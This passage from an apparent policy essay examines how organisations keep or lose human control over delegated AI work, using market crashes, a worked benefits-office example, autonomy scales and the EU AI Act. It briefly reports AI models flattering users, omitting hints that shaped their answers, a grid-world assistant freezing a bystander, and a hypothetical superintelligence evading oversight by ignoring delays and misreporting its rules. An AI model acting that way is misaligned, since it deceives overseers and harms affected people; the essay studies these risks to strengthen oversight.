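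In the two-firm game, dependence makes an agreement to restore review harder to reach by raising the cost of hiring and training reviewers. If both firms restored review together, each would earn 10 million more a year. If hiring and training cost each firm 60 million, the agreement would pay for itself in six years. At 200 million it would take 20 years, and few boards would sign. California could bar Waymo's driverless cars from freeways in November 2026 partly because many people in the state can still drive.

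### The crash of 6 May 2010

In stock trading, people lost control of the pace years ago and then recovered some of it. Computers now trade in far less time than a person needs to read a price. On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, the Dow Jones index of American shares fell to nearly 1,000 points below its opening level, then recovered most of the last, steepest part of that fall within minutes.

*Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* gives the American market regulators' account of the crash. A fund company used a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. The program was set to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price. Fast-trading firms bought some of the contracts and traded them rapidly among themselves, which raised the volume, so the program sold faster. It finished in about 20 minutes. An earlier sale of that size,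 for which the same company used both human traders and programs, had taken more than five hours.

At 2:45 p.m. an automatic safeguard at the futures exchange stopped trading in those contracts for five seconds. Their price then steadied and began to recover. Some individual shares kept trading at a penny or $100,000, and the exchanges later cancelled thousands of trades. Researchers have since disputed how much the one program mattered, and a British trader pleaded guilty to manipulating the same market. But the five-second halt is evidence that a very short break can help.

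Regulators soon added pauses for individual shares and strengthened the rules that halt the whole market. The market-wide rules stopped trading for 15 minutes on each of four days in March 2020. The rules also have drawbacks. On 24 August 2015, there were nearly 1,300 halts in individual shares and funds, and investors had trouble working out what some of the funds were worth.

People regained the ability to stop trading and think, though not the ability to approve each trade. Stopping did not lose any firm business to a rival, because an exchange halts everyone at once. A firm that had paused alone would have been in the position of the one that earns 35. AI research has no exchange through which all the work passes, so when OpenAI held back its largest run, its rivals could keep training.

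A halt also works only if the activity can safely stop for a while. After the five-second halt, the contracts still existed, and there were still people who knew roughly what they should cost. Developers can similarly pause a training run, save the model and resume later. A hospital or power grid that relied completely on AI could not stop for a week while people decided what to do.

### Firms whose AI fails

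Competition can also punish firms that delegate badly. In August 2012 Knight Capital, one of the largest traders of American shares, installed faulty software that sent many unintended orders. The firm lost more than $400 million in about 45 minutes, needed a rescue, and merged with a rival within a year. After California suspended Cruise's permits, its owner, General Motors, stopped funding the company's robotaxis in 2024. Either case gives managers a good reason to keep some human review.

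The reply is right about how large such losses can be. In the game, a firm without review loses only 15 a year to accidents. If it lost more than 50, the loss would outweigh the 30 it gains in customers and the 20 it saves on reviewers, and both firms would keep review without any law or agreement.

But competition discourages careless delegation only if losses come quickly and fall on the firm responsible. Knight's loss was obvious within the hour, and Knight bore all of it. The hospitals whose software missed two-thirds of sepsis cases had no such warning, and neither would an insurer whose AI slowly became unfair to people with unusual claims. If every firm used the same model, they would all fail in the same way, and customers would have no better firm to switch to. A firm might also accept a large risk if it expected to be far ahead of its rivals before anything went wrong.

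Competition also rewards reliability, which is different from human control. A firm that loses money to a bad AI system may buy a better one. If the new system cuts the firm's own accident costs from 15 to 5, the firm gains 45 instead of 35 by cutting review, so keeping people involved becomes more expensive as the AI improves. That may be fine for settling claims or selling shares, where customers mostly want good results. But a market that punishes only failures will not protect people's say in what counts as a good result where they want one, as with a town's budget or the values of the next AI model.

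### Trying to take work back

The most direct way to find out whether delegation can be reversed is to reverse some of it. A firm could do part of its work without AI for a week each year, with safeguards for customers, and record how much it finished, how many errors it made, and how many extra people it would have needed to keep up. The trend would matter more than any one result. If an insurer needed 20 extra assessors in the first year and 150 in the fourth, it would be losing the practical ability to go back, even if it never intended that.

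Researchers could test the competition game by following pairs of similar firms in which one cuts human review and the other keeps it, to see whether the second loses customers and then cuts review as well. A change in the law would provide a better test, for instance if one American state made firms fully liable for their AI's mistakes and its neighbour did not. If firms kept human review at the same rate in both states, competition would be a weaker force than it is in the game.

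Among AI companies, a long pause by one while the others carried on would be the most informative event. A two-week pause is too short to show much. If a company stopped for six months, kept its customers and investors, and came back with better supervision, the signatories of the July letter would have been too pessimistic about acting alone, but they would have been right if it restarted early because a rival had released a stronger model. Outside evaluators would need to see the company's reasons for restarting, since a company under pressure could easily describe either outcome as a success.

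## Design, deployment and dependence: the choices that keep or lose control

By the time a firm finds that it can't take work back from AI, people have already made most of the choices that caused the problem. They designed the system, decided who could overrule it and how much time those people would get, and let experienced staff leave. Because of these choices, two offices can use the same AI, employ the same number of people and settle the same number of claims, yet differ greatly in who makes the decisions.

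### Two benefits offices with the same output

Suppose a benefits office has five caseworkers, each with 400 minutes a day for claims. A claim takes 20 minutes by hand, so they settle 100 a day. An AI system starts drafting 600 decisions a day, of which 480 pay the claimant in full and 120 refuse or cut a benefit. The office sends out all 600, so its leverage has risen sixfold.

In an approve-all office, a caseworker has to approve every draft, which leaves 3 minutes 20 seconds for each. The screen shows a recommendation and a fluent summary. Approving takes one click, overruling means filling in a 15-minute form, and every decision takes effect at once.

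A split office spends the same 2,000 minutes differently.

| Work | Claims | Minutes each | Total minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caseworker decides a refusal or cut | 120 | 13 | 1,560 |
| Caseworker checks a random full payment | 24 | 10 | 240 |
| Caseworker settles a claim by hand, with the draft hidden | 10 | 20 | 200 |
| Full payment goes out unchecked | 446 | 0 | 0 |

Suppose the AI gets 5% of the refusals and cuts wrong, and 2% of the full payments. Each day, 6 people would then wrongly lose money and about 10 would wrongly receive it. Suppose also that hurried approvers catch 20% of the errors, a slightly higher rate than among the testers who saw a dangerous command from a coding agent, and that caseworkers with more time catch 70%. The approve-all office then misses about 5 wrongful refusals or cuts and 8 wrongful payments a day, while the split office misses about 2 and 9. The split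 office pays out a little more public money by mistake but harms fewer than half as many claimants.

If the slower checks also caught only 20%, rather than 70%, the split office would do no better on refusals and worse on payments. An office that adopts this plan should therefore plant errors and count how many its staff find.

The offices also differ in the three abilities that make up control.

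| Ability | Approve-all office | Split office |
|---|---|---|
| Set the goal | The system settles whatever the rules leave open | Staff write the rules, and the system asks when none fits |
| Know what the system is doing | Staff read summaries that the AI wrote | Staff read the documents behind every refusal and a sample of the payments |
| Change or stop it so that the outcome follows | Staff can reject a draft, but few have time to, and nobody has settled a claim by hand for years | Refusals take effect after two weeks, and staff can still settle 100 claims a day |

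Details the rules leave open can matter a great deal. Australia's Robodebt scheme, which began in 2015, spread people's yearly earnings evenly over every fortnight, then demanded money back from those who seemed to have earned too much while on benefits. Someone who had worked for half the year and honestly claimed benefits for the other half could get a bill. The government later agreed to repay A$721 million. Robodebt used simple software and officials chose the averaging rule themselves, but in the approve-all office, the AI could adopt such a rule without any official noticing.

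### Design: how independently the system acts

The split office can treat refusals and payments differently because designers choose how independently a system acts. Engineers have long had scales for this, which *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces back to Sheridan and Verplank's ten-level scale for operating undersea vehicles remotely. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, instead describe five roles for the user. An operator directs the agent, a collaborator shares planning and work with it, and a consultant advises while the agent leads. An approver only resolves problems and signs off risky steps, and an observer can watch and press an emergency off-switch.

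Feng and colleagues argue that an AI agent's level of autonomy is a design decision, separate from its capability. Developers can require even a very capable agent to consult its user before each action. So better AI need not mean less human involvement, though competition may push firms towards higher levels of autonomy anyway.

The level of autonomy alone doesn't show whether people are in control. Staff in the split office are closer to collaborators on refusals and little more than observers of most payments, yet they have more control overall than staff in the approve-all office, who are approvers for everything. Feng and colleagues ask how designers can prevent "meaningless rubber stamping" by approvers. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), which compares scales of autonomy, lists over-reliance as a risk even at the lowest level of one scale.

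They also propose that an independent body certify the highest level at which an agent may operate. To find an agent's level, testers would give it a helper and measure the least help it needs to pass a set of tasks. Nobody has yet shown that such certificates keep people in control. The test measures how much the agent needs people, which is different from how much say people have in what it does. For example, a system that needs no help with benefit claims could still be built to wait for a caseworker's decision.

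### Design: reasons and delays

Explanations meant to help people judge an AI's advice can backfire. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2021), Bansal and colleagues found that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's recommendation whether or not it was right. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2023), Vasconcelos and colleagues found that explanations did help people solving mazes when the maze was hard and the explanation made a wrong answer easy to spot.

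The split office should therefore show reasons that a caseworker can check quickly, such as the line in a bank statement and the rule it breaks. She can then check the line against the rule without trusting the AI's account of its own thinking, which may leave out what influenced its decision. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic added hints to test questions. When a hint changed Claude 3.7 Sonnet's answer, the model mentioned the hint only about a quarter of the time.

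Delay works differently, by giving someone time to object. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the US Supreme Court held that officials must offer welfare recipients a hearing before stopping their payments. The split office's two-week wait applies the same idea. It also gives 120 people a day a chance to check decisions about their own lives, and they have information that neither the caseworker nor the AI has.

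If half of the 120 decisions stop an existing payment of $20 a day, waiting two more weeks costs $16,800 for each day's decisions. Some claimants will also be too ill to reply to the letter or won't understand it. A decision that the office can reverse on paper may still do permanent harm, since a woman who loses her flat because her benefit stopped doesn't get it back when the office pays the arrears. Staging is a good remedy for most of the office's mistakes, but the office has to judge reversibility by what happens to the claimant.

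### Design: whether the system asks

A system can also ask its user when the rules leave a choice open. *HumanAgencyBench* (Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues, 2025) tested 25 models on this and five related behaviours: avoiding the manipulation of people's values, correcting misinformation, leaving important decisions to the user, encouraging learning and keeping social boundaries. Each model received 500 simulated requests per behaviour, and another model graded the answers. In the test about values, for instance, a user might care more about palindromes than money. A model scored well if it helped her act on that preference and badly if it steered her towards money.

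Average scores ranged from 24% for asking clarifying questions to 42% for avoiding value manipulation. The newest models in the study, such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, asked clarifying questions much more often, scoring between 62% and 81%. But the Claude 3.5 models scored about 90% on social boundaries, while the later Claude 4 models scored between 12% and 24%. OpenAI released o3 and GPT-4.1 within days of each other, yet o3 scored 49% on leaving important decisions to the user and GPT-4.1 scored 3.5%.

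These models are now old, but the pattern is still informative. Support for people's choices did not rise steadily with capability, so developers probably have to aim for it. Each test used a single English message written by an AI, which is very different from months of use in an office. The ideal behaviour is also open to dispute, and human graders agreed with one another less than the AI grader agreed with their average. Sturgeon and colleagues warn developers not to treat the scores as targets. A system that asked about all 600 claims would score well on clarifying questions but lose most of the leverage.

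### Design: pleasing people or preserving their choices

Developers partly determine whether a system asks by what they reward. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because the model had become too flattering. The company had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the training signal. A benefits system trained on caseworkers' approvals could similarly learn to write drafts that they approve when they are tired. The approval rate would rise, and managers would probably take that as a sign of quality.

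Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025), in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, tried a different reward. Their coding assistant learns to write whatever the programmer would predictably write next and to stop when a real choice comes up. From existing programs they take the longest continuation that satisfies

−log₂ P(continuation | program so far) < η

With the threshold η set to 0.32, the probability that a language model gives the whole continuation has to stay above 80%. If the next four tokens have probabilities of 0.99, 0.95, 0.90 and 0.50, the probability of the continuation after each token is 0.99, 0.94, 0.85 and 0.42. The assistant therefore learns to write the first three tokens and leave the fourth to the programmer.

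In simulations, this assistant beat others that had trained on continuations of fixed or random length. In a study with 18 people, 78% preferred it to a comparison assistant. It made about 208 suggestions per person, compared with 333 for the other, and people accepted 8.1% of them, compared with 6.2%. They also deleted less of what they had accepted. But the comparison assistant had no special training, so the study doesn't show how much of the benefit came from stopping at choices. All the tasks were programming puzzles.

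The larger problem is that the method finds unpredictable choices, which may not be the important ones. If 95% of claims with a missing bank statement are refused, an assistant trained this way would write "refuse" because it is the predictable next step, and leave the caseworker to choose the wording of the letter.

### Empowering one person at another's expense

An assistant that preserves its user's choices can take choices away from someone else. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) built small grid worlds containing a user, a bystander and an AI assistant that moves boxes. They trained the assistant either to maximise the user's empowerment, which measures how much the user's actions affect what happens next, or to work out the user's goal and help with it. They then compared the bystander's empowerment with its level when the assistant acted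 at random. The table shows how often the bystander had less empowerment with the trained assistant.

| What the assistant can do | Trained to empower the user | Trained to pursue the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push nearby boxes | 43% | 49% |
| Push or pull nearby boxes | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

The assistant never had a reason to harm the bystander. Yang and colleagues think the goal-pursuing assistant in the last row froze him because it treated his movements as interference. In another layout, the bystander started out trapped in a corner behind a box, and the assistant left the box there because the user never needed that corner.

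A five-by-five grid is much more crowded than most of life, so these percentages don't carry over to real offices, though the mechanism might. In the benefits office, the caseworker is the user and the claimant is the bystander. The caseworker might be delighted with an assistant that helps her clear her queue, even if it does so by closing every claim with a missing document.

Yang and colleagues also tested an assistant that gave the user's and the bystander's empowerment equal weight. It raised the bystander's empowerment in 52% of the 106 layouts where the user-only assistant had reduced it, and made no clear difference in the others. The user also reached fewer goals. There is no neutral way to choose the weights, so the office or lawmakers should decide how much the claimant's say counts against the length of the queue. A supplier that chooses the training objective may already have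 made that decision for them.

### Deployment: what makes human control meaningful

A good design can still fail if an organisation gives the people in charge no real chance to use it. Military planners faced this problem early, and campaigners and diplomats demanded "meaningful human control" over autonomous weapons without agreeing on what the phrase meant. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) explains the phrase using philosophers' work on when people are responsible for their actions.

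They argue that a person's presence isn't enough for human control, since that person may only be pressing a button whenever a light goes on. They set two conditions. The tracking condition requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts in its environment. The tracing condition requires that people can always trace an outcome to at least one human in the chain of design and operation.

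The office could test tracking with pairs of claims. The decision should change if the only difference is that one claimant missed her appointment because she was in hospital, but not if the only difference is her surname. Tracing requires a person who knew what the system could do and can answer for the result. A caseworker whose name is on 120 letters a day, and who reads each for three minutes, is a poor candidate, and the manager who set that reading time is a better one.

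These conditions are valuable because they apply to designers and managers as well as to whoever approves the last step. But they don't cover everything control means here. A system could respond to the right reasons, and its behaviour could trace back to an engineer who understood it well, while its users had no practical way to stop it.

### Deployment: who may overrule, and what it costs them

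In 2014, Polish employment offices began using software that sorted unemployed people into three profiles, which determined what help they could get. Clerks had the right to change the result, but *Profiling the Unemployed in Poland* (2015), by the Polish rights group Panoptykon Foundation, reported that they did so in fewer than one case in a hundred. The reasons it gave included lack of time and fear of repercussions from supervisors. Some clerks may have agreed with the software, so the low rate doesn't prove that they had lost control, but these reasons suggest that many felt unable to overrule it.

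The approve-all office creates the same pressure through its timetable. Each caseworker has 120 drafts a day. If she overrules 12 at 15 minutes each, she has 220 minutes left for the other 108, or about two minutes each. A conscientious caseworker therefore checks her remaining claims less well or misses her target. The split office removes this penalty by allowing 13 minutes for every refusal, whatever she decides. Managers could also protect staff who had good reason to overrule a draft but turned out to be wrong. We have little direct evidence on how much such protections help, though it is hard to see how oversight could work without them.

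### Deployment: making people think first

Designers can also make people form a view before they accept advice. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested this on 199 people in *To Trust or to Think* (2021). Participants had to replace an ingredient in a meal to reduce its carbohydrate content but keep its flavour. Some had to decide before they saw the AI's suggestion, some had to wait for it, and some saw it only if they asked. These groups accepted fewer wrong suggestions than people who simply got a suggestion with an explanation. Participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that helped most. The benefit was larger for people who enjoy thinking hard.

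*Who Goes First?* (Fogliato et al., 2022) found another drawback. Some veterinary radiologists were asked to record a provisional reading of an X-ray before seeing the AI's. They agreed with the AI less often than the others did, whether it was right or wrong, and when they disagreed with it they were less likely to ask for a colleague's opinion. Recording a reading first did not slow them down, but it seems to have made them more attached to that reading, which is useful only if their own judgement is good.

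The split office's caseworkers should probably decide first on the one or two questions they know most about, such as whether a claimant's explanation is believable, and leave the calculations to the AI. No trial has tested this arrangement over several years. People dislike being slowed down, so an office that surveys its staff may well drop the step of deciding first, even though it protects claimants.

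### Deployment: what European law requires

The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, including those that decide who is eligible for public benefits. Under the current text, on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, developers must build these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse it, and bring the system to a safe halt. They are also meant to stay aware of automation bias. Organisations that use such a system must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and support them, according to the Commission's *Article 26* page.

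These duties don't apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending regulation, published on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, postponed them because standards and national regulators weren't ready. They now start on 2 December 2027 for uses such as benefits, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in certain regulated products. Under *Article 111*, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, the rules cover a system already in use on the starting date only if someone significantly changes its design, although public authorities have to comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. A benefits office that installed its system this year could therefore run it for more than three years before Article 14 applied.

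The approve-all office might well claim to comply even then. Its caseworkers have training, a button to reject each draft and a button to stop the system. Article 14 sets no minimum time per decision or minimum share of errors that people must catch. A regulator could reply that nobody can oversee a system "effectively" in three minutes a claim, but would need evidence, ideally a count of how many planted errors the caseworkers catch. Without such tests, the law may lead to many more approvals without giving people much more control.

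### Dependence: keeping a way back

Staff can use their authority only while their office could manage without the system. The practice that keeps up their skills is easy to drop, because it takes time and produces nothing visible. Airlines have the most experience of maintaining skills alongside automation. Pilots practise handling failures in simulators, and in 2013 the US Federal Aviation Administration urged airlines to let them fly by hand more often when conditions allowed. Three years later, the Transportation Department's inspector general found that the agency had no good way of telling how often they did.

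In the split office, each caseworker settles two claims a day by hand, which takes 10% of her time. She doesn't see the AI's draft until afterwards, so these claims also test both her and the system. Two a day may be more than enough to keep the skill, or too few for a beginner to acquire it, but nobody has run a trial to find out.

Even with their skills intact, the five caseworkers could settle only 100 of the 600 daily claims without AI. Suppose 150 of the 600 are first claims from people who have no benefit yet. If staff took claims in the order they arrived, they would reach only 25 of these a day, and after ten working days 1,250 new claimants would be waiting without a benefit. A better plan would keep existing payments at last month's amount and put all five caseworkers on first claims, which would leave 500 people waiting after the same ten days. Some existing payments would be wrong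 for a while, but none would stop because of the outage.

A plan like this needs rehearsal. Netflix engineers wrote a program called Chaos Monkey that switches off the company's own servers at random during working hours, so that weaknesses show up while people are there to fix them. The office could run without AI for half a day every few months. It would learn whether the payment system can repeat last month's amounts and whether anyone still working there knows how to make it do so.

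The office could also send 30 claims a day to a second supplier, to keep the connection working and let staff compare the two systems' drafts. But two suppliers may share a weak point. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security firm CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, and a spare machine running the same software was no help.

Staff can take over from a system only if its records show what it has been doing. Organisations covered by Article 26 must keep a high-risk system's logs for at least six months, but a log may run to hundreds of pages per claim. The split office would also keep half a page on each refusal, with the facts, the rule and what would have changed the result, and a dated list of every rule in force. Courts may require something similar. In 2020 a court in The Hague stopped SyRI, a Dutch system for detecting welfare fraud, partly because outsiders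 could not verify how it worked. One practical test of the records is whether a new caseworker can use last month's to settle this month's claims in the same way.

### Which remedies last

Some of these remedies have much better evidence than others, and several get weaker as AI improves.

| Choice | Evidence so far | As AI becomes more capable |
|---|---|---|
| Show reasons that people can check | Fair, from short experiments | Weakens when a decision rests on more facts than a person can read |
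| Delay or stage decisions | Long use in law and finance, little testing with AI | Lasts if someone can still recognise harm in time |
| Ask before consequential steps | Mixed, since people approve most requests | Weakens, because the system chooses what to ask about |
| Train AI to preserve people's choices | Thin: grid worlds, simulations and 18 programmers | Unknown |
| Make people decide first | Fair, from short experiments | Fails once people's own judgement is much worse than the AI's |
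| Give overseers time and protection | Mostly indirect | Still necessary, but doesn't supply missing knowledge |
| Practise by hand | Good reasons from aviation, few trials with AI | Keeps only the old, smaller volume of work going |
| Rehearse a fallback | Strong in engineering | Lasts while a reduced service is tolerable |
| Keep a second supplier | Ordinary business practice | Helps with outages, less with shared faults |
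| Keep short, readable records | Little direct testing | Weakens as each summary has to leave out more |

Making people decide first is the clearest example of a remedy that becomes less useful as AI improves. If a caseworker is right 80% of the time, an AI is right 95% of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated, the caseworker will be right in about one in six of their disagreements. That is often enough to justify a second look at a refusal. If the AI improves to 99.5%, she will be right in only one in 50, and a second look will seldom be worth the time.

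The more durable remedies work even when the AI is cleverer than the people overseeing it. Caseworkers and lawmakers can still write the rule on irregular income, delay a refusal by two weeks and keep a smaller service running. These remedies would preserve people's power to set the goal and stop the system better than their knowledge of what it was doing. Even this depends on the AI respecting the delay and honestly reporting which rules it has applied. A superintelligence that did neither could probably get round all ten remedies.

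The two-week delay works unusually well in a benefits office because a claimant knows whether she was in hospital, even if the AI is far better than the staff at everything else. A decision about how to train the next AI model affects far more people, but none of them can check it against something they already know.
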